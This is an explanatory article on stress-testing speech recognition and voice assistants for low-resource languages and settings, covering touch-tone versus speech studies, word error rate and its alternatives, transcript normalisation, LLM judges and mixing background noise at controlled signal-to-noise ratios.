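# Stress-testing speech recognition and voice assistants for low-resource settings: noise, phones, speakers, code-switching and packet loss

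## Voice services in low-resource settings and how a stress test works

A voice service lets people get information or complete a task by speaking. For example, a farmer can ask what is eating the cotton, or a pensioner can check whether a payment has arrived. Most of these services rely on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text. The newer ones add a large language model so callers can speak in whole sentences instead of working through a menu. Developers tend to build and demonstrate these services with a cooperative speaker, a decent microphone and a quiet room. But many of the people who most need them call from a clinic corridor or a field with a pump running, on an old phone with a weak signal. Stress-testing means recreating those conditions and measuring how they affect the service.

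### Why voice, and the argument over touch-tone

Many people cannot use text interfaces. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026), which describes a voice agent that fills in enrolment forms over the phone, cites survey data from India in which more than half the women in the poorest fifth of households cannot read at all. *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* draws on two Indian studies with over 70 participants, which found that first-time users with low literacy could not use text interfaces and that even literate novices made many errors. Speech also works on equipment people already have. *Speech Interfaces for Equitable Access to Information Technology* (2007) made that argument but acknowledged that success stories were rare, because dialects vary and language resources are expensive to create.

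A voice service can play spoken prompts and let callers answer on the keypad instead of by speaking, as touch-tone menus do. Around 2009, researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether speech or keypad input was better.

Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, tested 45 farmers in Gujarat on a farm-advice line called Avaaj Otalo. Half used single spoken words and half used the keypad. Keypad users completed 74% of their tasks and speech users 61%, even though recognition accuracy was 94% and most of the testing took place in a quiet office. Farmers found one-word commands unnatural and had trouble recovering from errors. Speech users completed 67% of tasks when the recogniser made no errors and 42% when it made one or more. Patel, Chittamuru and colleagues (2010), in *Avaaj Otalo*, then ran the line for seven months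 with 51 farmers, who could use either speech or the keypad. Callers chose the keypad more often every week, and every user the researchers interviewed preferred it.

By contrast, *Speech vs. touch-tone* (Sherwani and colleagues, 2009) found that a well-designed speech interface outperformed the keypad among community health workers in Pakistan, for both literate and low-literate users. In Botswana, *HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems* (Sharma Grover, Plauche and Barnard, 2009) found similar performance for both, but users preferred the keypad.

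Recogniser quality does not explain the split. In the slides for their 2009 talk, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues put accuracy at 94% for their own system and 93% for the Pakistani one. The same comparison lists training for the health workers and none for the farmers, which looks like a better explanation. Training is not a complete explanation, though, because the Botswana users were trained too, and speech gave them no advantage even with a hidden human doing the recogniser's job perfectly. The keypad became the standard for phone services in developing regions, as Vashistha and Raza recount in *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities* (2021).

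The callers in India and Pakistan chose from fixed lists of commands, so these results are weak evidence of how a current voice agent would compare with a keypad. Callers can't use a keypad to describe a sick cow. But the finding about errors probably still applies, even though the recognisers are out of date, and pressing 1 and then 5 is still safer than saying "fifteen" next to a running pump.

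### What low-resource means

"Low-resource" can describe a language or a place, and one can be low-resource without the other. Faroese has little recorded speech to train on, but its speakers have good phones and fast networks. Hindi has far more data than most Indian languages, but a Hindi speaker may call on a basic handset from a village with poor signal.

The shortage of language data is partly a lack of variety. In ICTworks' *Voice Isn’t Failing LMICs* (2026), the nonprofit CLEAR Global lists typical gaps. Portuguese models follow European or Brazilian usage and fail people in Angola or Mozambique. Existing datasets overrepresent young, urban men, and most standard models cannot handle speakers who mix languages. The post doesn't give error rates, but a tester can check for each of these gaps.

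Phones are the next constraint. Only 24% of Africa's population owned a smartphone in 2024, against 56% worldwide, according to industry data in TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Even among mobile internet users in Sub-Saharan Africa, as many as 60% go online with a feature phone or a 3G smartphone, according to *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) from GSMA, the mobile operators' industry body. GSMA (2026) calculated that an entry-level internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of their average monthly income at the end of 2025, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Memory prices have since pushed handset prices up further, so old phones will be in use for years, and a test that leaves them out will overstate how well the service works.

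Mobile networks reach more people than phones do. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a report for the news agency Xinhua, cites ITU figures showing that 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, but in low-income countries only 32% use the internet, while 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. The gap between phone ownership and internet use is large, but it is only a rough guide to how many people can be reached by phone but not through an app, because the two percentages have slightly different bases. In Africa, 4G covered 83% of the population in 2025, according to Baburajan K (2026) in *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026*, so the handset is often older technology than the network. None of these coverage figures measures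 call quality at a particular location.

Money also limits the provider as much as the caller. Services for poor callers often cover the cost of calls through toll-free numbers. In 2011 the pilot of Polly, a service for sending friends voice messages with comic effects, grew from 32 users to over 2,000 in three weeks. Vashistha and Raza write that its team then had to shut it down because they lacked phone capacity and could not sustain the airtime costs. An agent that asks every caller to repeat themselves uses up this kind of budget faster.

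### One request, from mouth to action

Suppose a farmer phones a service to leave instructions for a neighbour who will spray her cotton in the morning. She says, "mix fifteen millilitres of the spray in each litre." The service should save the dose and pass it on, but "fifteen" becomes "fifty", and the neighbour mixes more than three times the intended amount. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error in a delivery address, where a parcel for number fifteen goes to number fifty. The two words start alike but differ in the stress, the second vowel and a quiet final "n", and these sounds can be distorted or lost before the service saves the dose.

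The trouble can start with the speaker. Her accent, dialect and age all affect how the number sounds, and she may say it in a different language from the rest of the sentence. The microphone also picks up the pump, any echo from nearby walls, and anyone else who is talking. The farther away she holds the phone, the weaker her voice is relative to these other sounds. Software in the handset then usually tries to suppress noise and even out the volume, but it can remove soft speech sounds along with the hiss.

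Next, a codec compresses the speech for transmission and restores it at the other end, losing some detail. Along the way, the network may drop short pieces of audio or deliver them too late to use, which is called packet loss.

At the receiving end, voice activity detection (VAD) determines when someone is speaking and when they have finished. An error at this step can lead to a wrong dose even if every word is recognised correctly. If the farmer says "fifty", pauses, and then says "sorry, fifteen", a detector that treats the pause as the end of her turn will send the wrong number onward before she has corrected it. Ivry and colleagues class this as a timing failure, distinct from content failures, where the agent gets the words wrong, and source failures, where it mistakes a bystander's words for the user's.

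What happens next depends on the design. A cascade chains together speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. Dalmia and colleagues built FormBharo this way, with fixed rules to check the answers. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and answers in audio without needing a separate transcription step. If a cascade saves the wrong dose, a tester can use the transcript to see whether the recogniser wrote "fifty" or the language model garbled a correct "fifteen". A speech-to-speech model may leave no transcript, so the tester has to work from the recording, the action and the reply. The disadvantage of a cascade is that its language model normally receives only text, so if the recogniser writes "fifty", the text doesn't show that the sound was doubtful.

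With either design, the model then makes a tool call, which is an instruction to other software, in this case to store the dose. Because of the misheard word, the software stores the wrong dose. A rule that rejects implausible numbers might catch the error, but only if the service has correctly identified the farmer's product and has a maximum dose for it.

Last, the service speaks its reply, "Saved, fifty millilitres per litre." The farmer can object if she can hear it clearly over the pump, through the same network and a small loudspeaker.

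### Phone call, live app audio, voice note

Some requests skip part of that route. People reach voice services by ordinary phone call, by live audio inside an app, or by sending a recorded voice note, and the weak points differ by method.

| | Phone call | Live audio in an app | Recorded voice note |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | Any phone and a voice signal | Usually a smartphone, with a steady data connection | An internet-enabled phone and a data connection now and then |
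| When the network loses audio | A gap, or estimated sound in its place | A gap, estimated sound, or a frozen call | The phone sends the data again; the note arrives late or not at all |
| What marks the end of a turn | VAD | VAD | The user stops recording |
| When the agent can ask again | Within seconds | Within seconds | In a later message, perhaps after the user has gone |

Cutting random gaps into voice notes therefore tests for a problem that their users rarely have. Failed uploads, long rambling recordings and unanswered questions are more realistic. Tests of live audio need gaps, pauses and interruptions. Many phone connections carry a narrower range of sound than an app can, and phone calls may also use internet-style transmission. Patel and colleagues report that in the Avaaj Otalo pilot, calls came in over the public telephone network and a gateway converted them to an internet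 calling protocol before the audio reached the recogniser.

### Changing one thing at a time

The basic unit of a stress test is a matched pair, two runs of the same request that differ only in one added difficulty. For the farmer's request, a tester mixes pump noise into a copy of her recording and gives both versions to the same agent. Ivry and colleagues specify that both runs use identical settings, start with a new conversation and no earlier orders on record, and have the simulated user follow the same rule for answering questions. Asking the farmer to repeat the sentence beside a real pump would give a more natural recording, but people change how they speak in noise, so both her speech and the background noise would differ.

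Pairing clean and noisy calls matters because accuracy under noise and sensitivity to noise are different quantities. Suppose one service saves the right dose in 90 of 100 clean calls and 70 of 100 noisy ones, while another manages 60 and 58. The farmer beside the pump is better off with the first service, even though noise lowers its score by 20 points and the second's by only 2. Better noise handling could recover much of what the first service loses, but the second struggles with the language or the task even without noise. A team that tested the second service only on noisy calls would see 58%, blame the pump, and might spend its money on noise suppression that could recover about two points. This risk is greatest for languages with little training data, where the clean score is often already poor.

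Ivry and colleagues cite an experiment in which Laskar and colleagues turned written tool-use requests into speech and added noise. Performance changed only modestly across the noise levels, so most of the errors in the noisy condition would have occurred anyway.

A tester also has to decide what counts as correct once the audio has changed. If "fifteen" is still audible over the pump, the right dose is still fifteen. If a dropout removes the number completely and nothing else reveals it, the agent should ask. Under the scoring rules that Ivry and colleagues propose, an agent that guesses fails, even if the guess is right. Some changes also alter the correct answer. For example, if the tester adds a second voice to a recording, the correct reply to "how many people are speaking?" is no longer one.

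Comparing one clean recording with its noisy version proves very little, because many agents give varying answers to identical audio. A single change from "fifteen" to "fifty" may have nothing to do with the noise. A simple check is to run each clean recording twice, which shows how often the outcome changes when no noise is added. The test then needs enough requests and speakers to distinguish the effect of the noise from this background variation.

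Ivry and colleagues have not yet run their procedure across real agents, and the numbers in their worked example are hypothetical. They also point out a weakness in a simple version of the test, which would add noise only to the opening instruction. The pump would still be running when the agent asks the farmer to repeat the dose, so the farmer's reply would be noisy too.

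## Word error rate, what it misses and what can replace it

A matched pair needs a score for each run, and in speech recognition that score is nearly always word error rate (WER). To calculate it, the tester needs a reference transcript, meaning a written record of what the speaker actually said. Software lines up the recogniser's output with the reference in whichever way needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

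WER = (S + D + I) / N

The farmer's instruction, "mix fifteen millilitres of the spray in each litre", has nine words. Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" is one substitution and dropping "the" is one deletion, so either error alone gives a WER of 1/9, or 11.1%, but only the wrong number endangers the crop. A recogniser that drops "the" in every call would therefore tie on a WER leaderboard with one that gets the dose wrong in every call.

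### Scores above 100%, and totals versus averages

WER can go above 100% because it divides the number of errors by the number of words the caller said, and a recogniser can add any number of extra words. If a caller says "yes please" and the recogniser writes "yes please thank you for calling", four inserted words divided by two spoken words gives 200%. One cause, according to *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026), is decoder looping, where the recogniser gets stuck and keeps producing text. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (M S, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) reports a WER of 125.6% for OpenAI's Whisper model on Odia. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) reports 287.4% for a small version of Whisper on Malayalam.

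Match error rate, unlike word error rate, cannot exceed 100%, because its denominator includes the errors as well as the correctly recognised words (H): (S + D + I) / (S + D + I + H). Whisper's match error rate on Odia was 100.0%, so it recognised practically no words correctly.

The score also depends on how the recordings are combined. Suppose a test contains the spray sentence, with one error in nine words, and a one-word reply, "yes", which the recogniser hears as "yet". Pooling the errors gives two errors in ten words, or 20%. Averaging the two recordings' scores gives 55.6%. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026), a benchmark of African speech that mixes languages, pools errors so that long utterances get their full weight. Pooling is a sensible default, but it can hide failures on one-word replies, which voice services rely on to confirm things. It is therefore worth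 reporting both figures, which can be calculated from the same test results.

Scoring also needs a rule for blank transcripts. Ashungafac and colleagues count a blank as the deletion of every word. If the scoring software skipped blanks instead, a recogniser could get a better score by returning nothing on the noisiest calls.

### Normalisation

Suppose the recogniser writes "Mix 15 ml of the spray in each litre." Every word is right, but a plain-text comparison with the reference counts "Mix", "15", "ml" and "litre." as substitutions, giving a WER of 44.4%. Testers therefore normalise both texts (put them into a standard form) before comparing them. Lower-casing and removing punctuation reduces the WER to 22.2%, still twice that of the transcript with "fifty". It reaches zero only when the software also treats "15 ml" and "fifteen millilitres" as equivalent.

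The effect on real transcripts is just as large. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average WER of 21.83% on the raw text and 11.29% after lower-casing and removing punctuation. A fuller set of replacements brought it to 10.16%, which means more than half of the apparent errors were formatting.

The way numbers are written can reverse which of two transcripts has the lower word error rate (WER). In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) ran Whisper on English speech from the European Parliament, once without a prompt and once with a prompt that made it write numbers as words. Against a reference that also wrote numbers as words, the prompted version had a slightly lower WER, 8.38% against 8.46%. When they converted the numbers in both texts to digits, the unprompted version had the lower WER, 7.87% against 8.36%. In a set of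 Polish parliamentary speeches, which contain many dates and sums of money, the number format changed WER by up to two percentage points.

Converting numbers to digits also changes N, the number of words in the reference. The year 1984 is one word in German and six in French, so replacing it with digits shortens the French reference, and each remaining error then raises WER by more. The conversion software also makes mistakes. Kacprzak and Fraś found that Whisper's English normaliser, which many benchmarks use, gave a correct transcript 29% WER because one text had "am" and the other "a.m." It also treats "mm" as a hesitation sound and deletes it, so the unit disappears from "0.01 mm", which would matter to a service that reports rainfall in millimetres.

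Ashungafac and colleagues delete fillers such as "um", "uh", "mm-hmm" and "uh-huh" from both the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, because human transcribers and recognisers are inconsistent about writing them down. That makes sense for their recordings, which come from podcasts and videos. On a phone service, "mm-hmm" may be a farmer's whole answer to "Is fifteen right?", so a test of that service should keep it.

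**Diacritics.** Many testers strip accents and tone marks, which lowers WER. Ashungafac and colleagues keep them, because without marks the Yoruba word "igba" could mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg", and a recogniser that confused these words would be scored as correct. Keeping the marks also makes their scores for Yoruba and Igbo look worse than scores from studies that strip them, even for identical output.

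Normalisation does more damage in Indian scripts. For languages other than English, Whisper's normaliser replaces all Unicode marks with spaces, and in Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam these marks include the vowel signs. Manohar and colleagues showed that this breaks words into strings of consonants, which hides vowel errors and inflates N, the reference word count, because one word becomes several. Normalisation cut Malayalam WER by 152.2 points, from 287.4% to 135.2%, Tamil by 41.5 points and Hindi by 21.9. It cut English and Finnish, where the normaliser works properly, by only 5.1 and 3.2. The developers of several other models, including Meta's, adopted the same normaliser, so published error rates for Indian languages can be far too low.

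Whisper's developers gave a different warning in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Because they had built their normaliser alongside the model, it might correct for Whisper's transcription quirks better than for those of other systems. They found little difference between it and an independent normaliser on most datasets, but on a few, theirs lowered Whisper's word error rate noticeably more.

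**Variant spellings.** General rules aren't enough for languages without a settled spelling. Ashungafac and colleagues had linguists write a separate normaliser for each of 12 languages, then had native speakers check it. The rules cover accepted spellings, word boundaries and local spellings of English loanwords. They are not public, so other teams can't reproduce the scores exactly.

Comparing matched clean and noisy runs cancels some of these problems, since a formatting penalty usually affects both. But if the recogniser writes "15" in one run and "fifteen" in the other, the difference will look like an effect of noise. Testers should save the raw transcripts so they can rescore them with a better normaliser.

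### Six scores for the same two mistakes

Normalisation removes false errors, but word error rate still counts the "fifty" mistake and a missing "the" equally. The table shows how several other proposed measures would score the two mistakes, and the sections below explain the calculations.

| Measure | "fifty" for "fifteen" | "the" missing |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Character error rate | 6.0% | 8.0% |
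| Orthographically informed WER | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Agriculture-weighted WER | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Entity match (higher is better) | 0% | 100% |
| Answer error rate, with three questions | 33.3% | 0% |

### Character error rate

Character error rate (CER) uses the same formula as WER but counts characters instead of words. The spray sentence has 50 characters, including spaces. Turning "fifteen" into "fifty" takes three edits, while dropping "the" and its space takes four, so the harmless mistake gets the higher CER.

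The case for CER comes from languages where the word is a poor unit for counting errors. *WAXAL* (2026), which presents a large collection of African speech, explains that a single written word in Luganda or Shona can contain the subject, tense and object of a sentence. If the recogniser gets one sound wrong, WER counts the whole word as wrong. Differences in spacing can also inflate WER. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) gives a Māori sentence that differs from its reference only by a space inside the word for "computer", yet has a WER of 40% and a CER of 4.2%.

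K and colleagues also asked 20 people per language to rate transcripts from four recognisers. They then correlated the ranking from these ratings with the ranking from each measure, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Language | Correlation with WER | Correlation with CER |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Malayalam | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.41 | 0.46 |

CER is slightly closer than WER to human opinion in all three languages, but in Malayalam and Arabic neither measure is close. The raters also had no particular use in mind. Someone who knew the number was a pesticide dose would probably have rated "fifty" more harshly.

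CER can be too lenient as well. A single Luganda word can contain the subject and the tense, so one wrong letter may change who did something or when. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025) notes that WER is still the dominant measure even though it reveals little about errors in tone. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) described each speech sound by 24 features, such as whether it is nasal or how high the tongue sits, and calculated the share of relevant features that the recogniser got wrong. They scored tone separately.

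On Yoruba, the best model had a WER of 78.8%, a CER of 30.5% and a feature error rate of 15.1%, so most of the wrong words were near misses. But its tone error rate was 37.2%, and tone distinguishes words in Yoruba. On Uneme, an endangered Nigerian language that was absent from the model's original training data, feature error was 26.7% but WER was 99.7%. Hardly any words in those transcripts were right, so they would be of little use to callers. These were small experimental models (the best scored 51.1% WER even on English), so the figures don't show what a good current system can do. The breakdown can still help a developer decide what to fix.

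### Accepting more than one spelling

For Indian languages, much of the WER comes from disagreements about spelling. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output in 22 languages and leave anything acceptable unchanged. The corrected text differed from the original human transcript of the same recording by an average of 20.4% WER. Some of that came from genuine mistakes and unclear audio, but a perfect recogniser would still get a poor score against either text.

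Their alternative, orthographically informed WER, replaces the single reference with a list of acceptable forms for each word or phrase:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the whole transcript and proposes variants. These include alternative vowel signs, split or merged compounds, loanword spellings and numbers as digits.
2. Native speakers add missing variants and remove wrong ones. This takes 1.2 minutes per utterance, against 2.4 minutes for transcribing it again.
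3. The scoring software compares the recogniser's output with every variant and keeps the alignment with the fewest errors.

The error rate of Canary, the best recogniser in the comparison, fell by an average of 6.3 points. The gap between Canary and Gemini shrank from 18.1 points to 11.5, and in Tamil from 17.4 to 4.3. Most of the original Tamil gap was therefore due to spelling, which could have misled a team choosing between the two for a Tamil service.

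Gemini both proposed the variants and competed in the test, so the lists may favour its spellings. Tamil error rates fell by 14.4 points on average across all the systems, though, so this bias probably isn't the main explanation for the drop. The new score is still 6.9 points above the error rate that the human corrections imply. Bhogale and colleagues attribute the remainder to ambiguous audio, and it may also arise because people who correct an existing transcript tend to leave in wording they would never have typed themselves.

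This measure is the best of the group for counting the words a recogniser really got wrong. It weights every word equally, so an error on "fifty" still counts as one wrong word in nine.

### Weighting farm vocabulary

M S and colleagues at Digital Green, which runs the farmer advice service Farmer.Chat, proposed a version of WER that gives farm words more weight. Core terms such as crops and pests get a weight of 4, closely related terms such as soil and weather get 3, quantities and places get 2, and everything else gets 1. Agriculture-weighted WER is the total weight of the errors divided by the total weight of the reference transcript.

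In the spray sentence, suppose "spray" has a weight of 4, the number and the two units have 2 each, and the other five words have 1 each, for a total of 15. The wrong number, "fifty", adds 2/15, or 13.3%, to the weighted error rate, and a missing "the" adds 6.7%, so the more serious error correctly counts for more. But mishearing "spray" would add 26.7%, twice as much as the wrong dose, even though the neighbour would probably work out what the farmer meant.

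They tested ten recognition systems on 10,934 real voice queries to Farmer.Chat in Hindi, Telugu and Odia, although not every system supported all three languages. The best WER was 16.2% in Hindi, 33.2% in Telugu and 35.1% in Odia. In Hindi, the weighted rate changed the ranking. These are the five systems with the lowest weighted rates. Where a system can separate speakers, its scores cover only the main speaker.

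| Hindi system | WER | Match error rate | Agriculture-weighted WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Vaani | 16.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% |
| Azure | 25.6% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 30.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 16.2% | 14.4% | 24.5% |

Google Speech-to-Text ranked first by WER but fifth by the weighted rate, while Gemini moved from third to first. M S and colleagues conclude that Google's errors fall disproportionately on farm terms. An example of such an error is transcribing "gehun" (wheat) as "gaon" (village).

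The paper's Google result looks solid, but some of its other conclusions look weaker. The paper treats a weighted rate below WER as a sign that a system handles farm vocabulary well. If every word had the same weight, the formula would give exactly the WER. Yet in 11 of the 24 results across the three languages, the weighted rate is within a point of the match error rate instead. For example, Sarvam AI's weighted rate for Telugu is 32.5%, far below its WER of 46.5%. The paper presents this as a strength in farm terms, but the match error rate is 32.0%. Much of the apparent strength may come from how the calculation treats inserted words.

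M S and colleagues chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that different weights could change the rankings. The weights also magnify any spelling or vocabulary problem in the reference. One of the frequent Hindi "errors" they list is "makai" for "makka". Both words mean maize, but this harmless swap counts twice as much as a wrong dose because it involves a crop name.

### Checking the values that matter

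Entity match measures only the values that the service needs, such as a dose, a date or an account number. The tester marks these values and calculates the share that are transcribed correctly. If "fifteen millilitres" is the only marked value in the spray sentence, a transcript that changes "fifteen" to "fifty" scores 0%, while one that only omits "the" scores 100%.

*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of this kind with 300 recordings of English workplace speech and 1,482 marked values. The recognisers Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER of about 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. Dalmia and colleagues found a similar discrepancy between WER and a meaning-based rate when they built FormBharo.

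Even a high entity match rate can leave many requests incomplete. In a separate run of the same benchmark by the evaluation company Vals AI, the best system matched 91.36% of the values but completed only 67.67% of tasks. Each recording contains about five values. If the system gets each value right at that rate and its errors are independent, it will get all five right in about 64% of recordings, and it would fill in a ten-field form correctly even less often.

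In the same run, recognisers got 98–99% of plain numbers and measurements right, so a simple dose in clear English speech is an easy case. The benchmark doesn't show how the same systems would do with Odia or pump noise. To find out, a team would have to mark the values in its own recordings, which is less work than it sounds because most services act on only a few kinds of value.

### Asking questions about the transcript

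Entity match requires someone to decide in advance what matters. Answer error rate leaves that to a language model. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, introduced it with this procedure:

1. One language model reads the reference transcript and writes questions about it.
2. Another model answers the questions twice, once from the reference and once from the recogniser's output.
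3. A more powerful model compares each pair of answers and marks whether they mean the same thing.

Answer error rate is the proportion of questions with differing answers. For the spray sentence, the questions might be how much to mix, what to mix and what to mix it into. The error "fifty" changes one of the three answers, and a missing "the" changes none.

Pulikodan and colleagues measured answer error rate for seven open recognition models on three sets of English recordings. On the parliamentary recordings, Whisper's large version had about half the WER of its base version (18.96% against 36.91%), but their answer error rates were almost the same (43.45% and 45.05%). They suggest that the models make mistakes on the same rare words, which carry much of the meaning and are hard for a language model to repair.

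Some answer errors may come from the models that answer the questions and compare the answers, rather than from the recogniser. On recordings of people reading books aloud, one recogniser had a WER of only 2.76% but an answer error rate of 26.43%. So few word errors seem unlikely to have changed a quarter of the answers. The answering model may give different answers to the same question from the same text, or the comparing model may reject answers that agree. Pulikodan and colleagues don't report what happens when both sets of answers come from the reference transcript. Without that check, which is equivalent to running each clean recording twice, nobody can tell how much of the 26% is due to the recogniser.

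The problem seems fixable. *CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used three fixed questions per utterance and had people check them. Rerunning the models that answer the questions and compare the answers changed at most about 1% of the verdicts.

### When a language model does the scoring

Answer error rate depends on language models at every step, and Voice Code Bench uses one to decide whether a value can be recovered from the transcript. These models also make mistakes, and they are likely to make more in the languages where the recogniser is weakest.

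*Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models agreed with human annotators 92–94% of the time about which transcript was better, more often than the older measures did. There is much less evidence for low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey, found 650 papers that mention language models as judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge, and earlier work had found judges to be less consistent in low-resource languages.

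M S and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how useful each Farmer.Chat transcript would be for answering the farmer's question. It rated 45.2% of the Telugu transcripts excellent but only 32.1% of the Hindi ones, although the Telugu WER was twice as high. Telugu queries tend to be shorter, and their errors may fall on less important words. GPT-4o may also be a more lenient judge in Telugu. Without ratings from Telugu and Hindi speakers, we can't tell which explanation is right. Ashungafac and colleagues avoided a related problem by leaving out an optional step in which a language model corrects the transcript before scoring, because the results would then partly measure how well that model knew each language.

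A judge can be too weak or too capable. A large model may recover the right value from a garbled transcript that the smaller model in the service couldn't interpret. The recogniser then gets credit for a request that would fail in practice.

Some teams make the judge more consistent by swapping the order of the two texts and combining several rounds of judgement, as *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) describes. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct repeated errors, such as misreading the same Telugu word every time. A better check is to give the judge cases with known answers. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this for written responses in several languages by damaging a good response and testing whether the judge prefers the original. A voice team could do the same with correct Telugu transcripts by changing the dose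 in half of them and respelling a harmless word in the other half. If the judge misses the changed doses or penalises the respellings, the team shouldn't use it for Telugu.

The team may not need a judge to check the dose. A short script can convert the number words in both transcripts to digits and compare 15 with 50. Someone has to write the conversion rules for each language, but native speakers can check them once, and the script will then give the same result every time.

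## Background noise at graded levels

One clean call and one noisy call don't show how much noise a service can take. The pump may hum in the background or nearly drown the farmer out, so a test needs several levels of noise. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

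At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

### Mixing to a target level

To make a noisy copy of a recording, the tester multiplies every sample of a noise clip by the same number and adds the result to the speech. Power is the average of the squared samples, so the multiplier is a square root:

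multiplier = √(speech power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10)))

If the speech and noise start with equal power, the noise amplitude must be scaled to reach a target signal-to-noise ratio. For 5 dB, the power ratio is 10^(5/10), or 3.16, so the multiplier is √(1/3.16), or 0.56. The multiplier is 1 for 0 dB and 1.78 for −5 dB.

The tester should measure speech power only where the farmer is talking. If she is silent for half the recording, averaging over all of it halves her measured power, so the formula adds too little noise. A mix labelled 5 dB would be 8 dB while she speaks, and hesitant speakers would get an easier test than fluent ones. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues avoid this in *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) by calculating speech and noise power over the non-silent parts. Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues use the whole recording in *ASR Under Noise* (2025), a study of Javanese and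 Sundanese, but this probably matters less because their speakers read short sentences aloud.

Noise already in the original recording lowers the final SNR. If a "clean" clip has an SNR of 15 dB, adding noise at 15 dB doubles the noise power and brings the true SNR down to about 12 dB. Overlooking this is a common mistake in languages where the only available recordings come from volunteers' phones.

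The tester should add noise before applying the handset's noise suppression and the codec's compression, because noise from a real pump reaches the microphone before either step. Mixing in noise doesn't reproduce echo or clipping, so those need separate tests.

Finally, researchers should state exactly how they set the noise level. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) added white noise at "-10dB" to accented English but did not define the figure as an SNR. The best recogniser's WER on the Australian speaker's summaries rose from 5.10% to 10.87%. At a true SNR of −10 dB, a model that Pranida and colleagues fine-tuned on clean Sundanese speech had a WER of 79%. The languages and models differ, but the noise in *PAREDA* was probably much quieter than it would be at an SNR of −10 dB.

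### Choosing the noise

Two noises at the same SNR can reduce recognition accuracy by very different amounts. Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues found in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* (2017) that bus noise changes slowly and lies mostly below 400 Hz, while noise in a pedestrian area varies more and covers a wider range of frequencies. A low rumble leaves many consonants audible, but white noise masks the quiet, high-pitched ones because it has equal energy at all frequencies.

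White noise is easy to generate, and many tests use it. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) compared it with recordings of offices, cafés and traffic from DEMAND, a public collection of noise. They ran several recognisers, including versions of Whisper, on English, Italian and German, and changed the pitch and speed of the speech. Larger models were generally more robust, though changes in timing and frequency still made them perform worse. Results were more stable in Italian and German than in English, possibly because those two languages have more regular spelling.

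To interpret the noisiest conditions, Katkov and colleagues also estimated how much of the speech remained audible at particular moments and frequencies. This is a useful addition to SNR because if noise completely covers the word "fifteen", transcribing it wrongly isn't evidence of a weak recogniser.

Training results also suggest that white noise is a poor substitute for real noise. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) describes fine-tuning two speech models on 50 hours of English–Hindi data with different kinds of added noise. White noise prepared the models for real environments much less well than noise recorded in 12 real settings. Pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, was better than white noise but still worse than the real recordings.

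Testers should use pump and tractor noise for a farm service, traffic noise for a roadside service, and corridor chatter for a clinic line. One recording of each isn't enough, because Vincent and colleagues found that two café recordings could differ greatly, so a tester should visit several clinics and record several pumps. If the developer trained the recogniser with noise from a public collection, the test should use noise from somewhere else.

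Wind can overload a microphone, and adding a wind recording to clean speech doesn't reproduce that distortion, so it's better to record some speech outdoors. For sudden noises such as a clang or a car horn, an SNR averaged over the whole clip hides how loud the noise is at its peak. The tester should also control which word the noise covers, because a clang over "please" may have no effect, while the same clang over "fifteen" can make the transcribed dose wrong.

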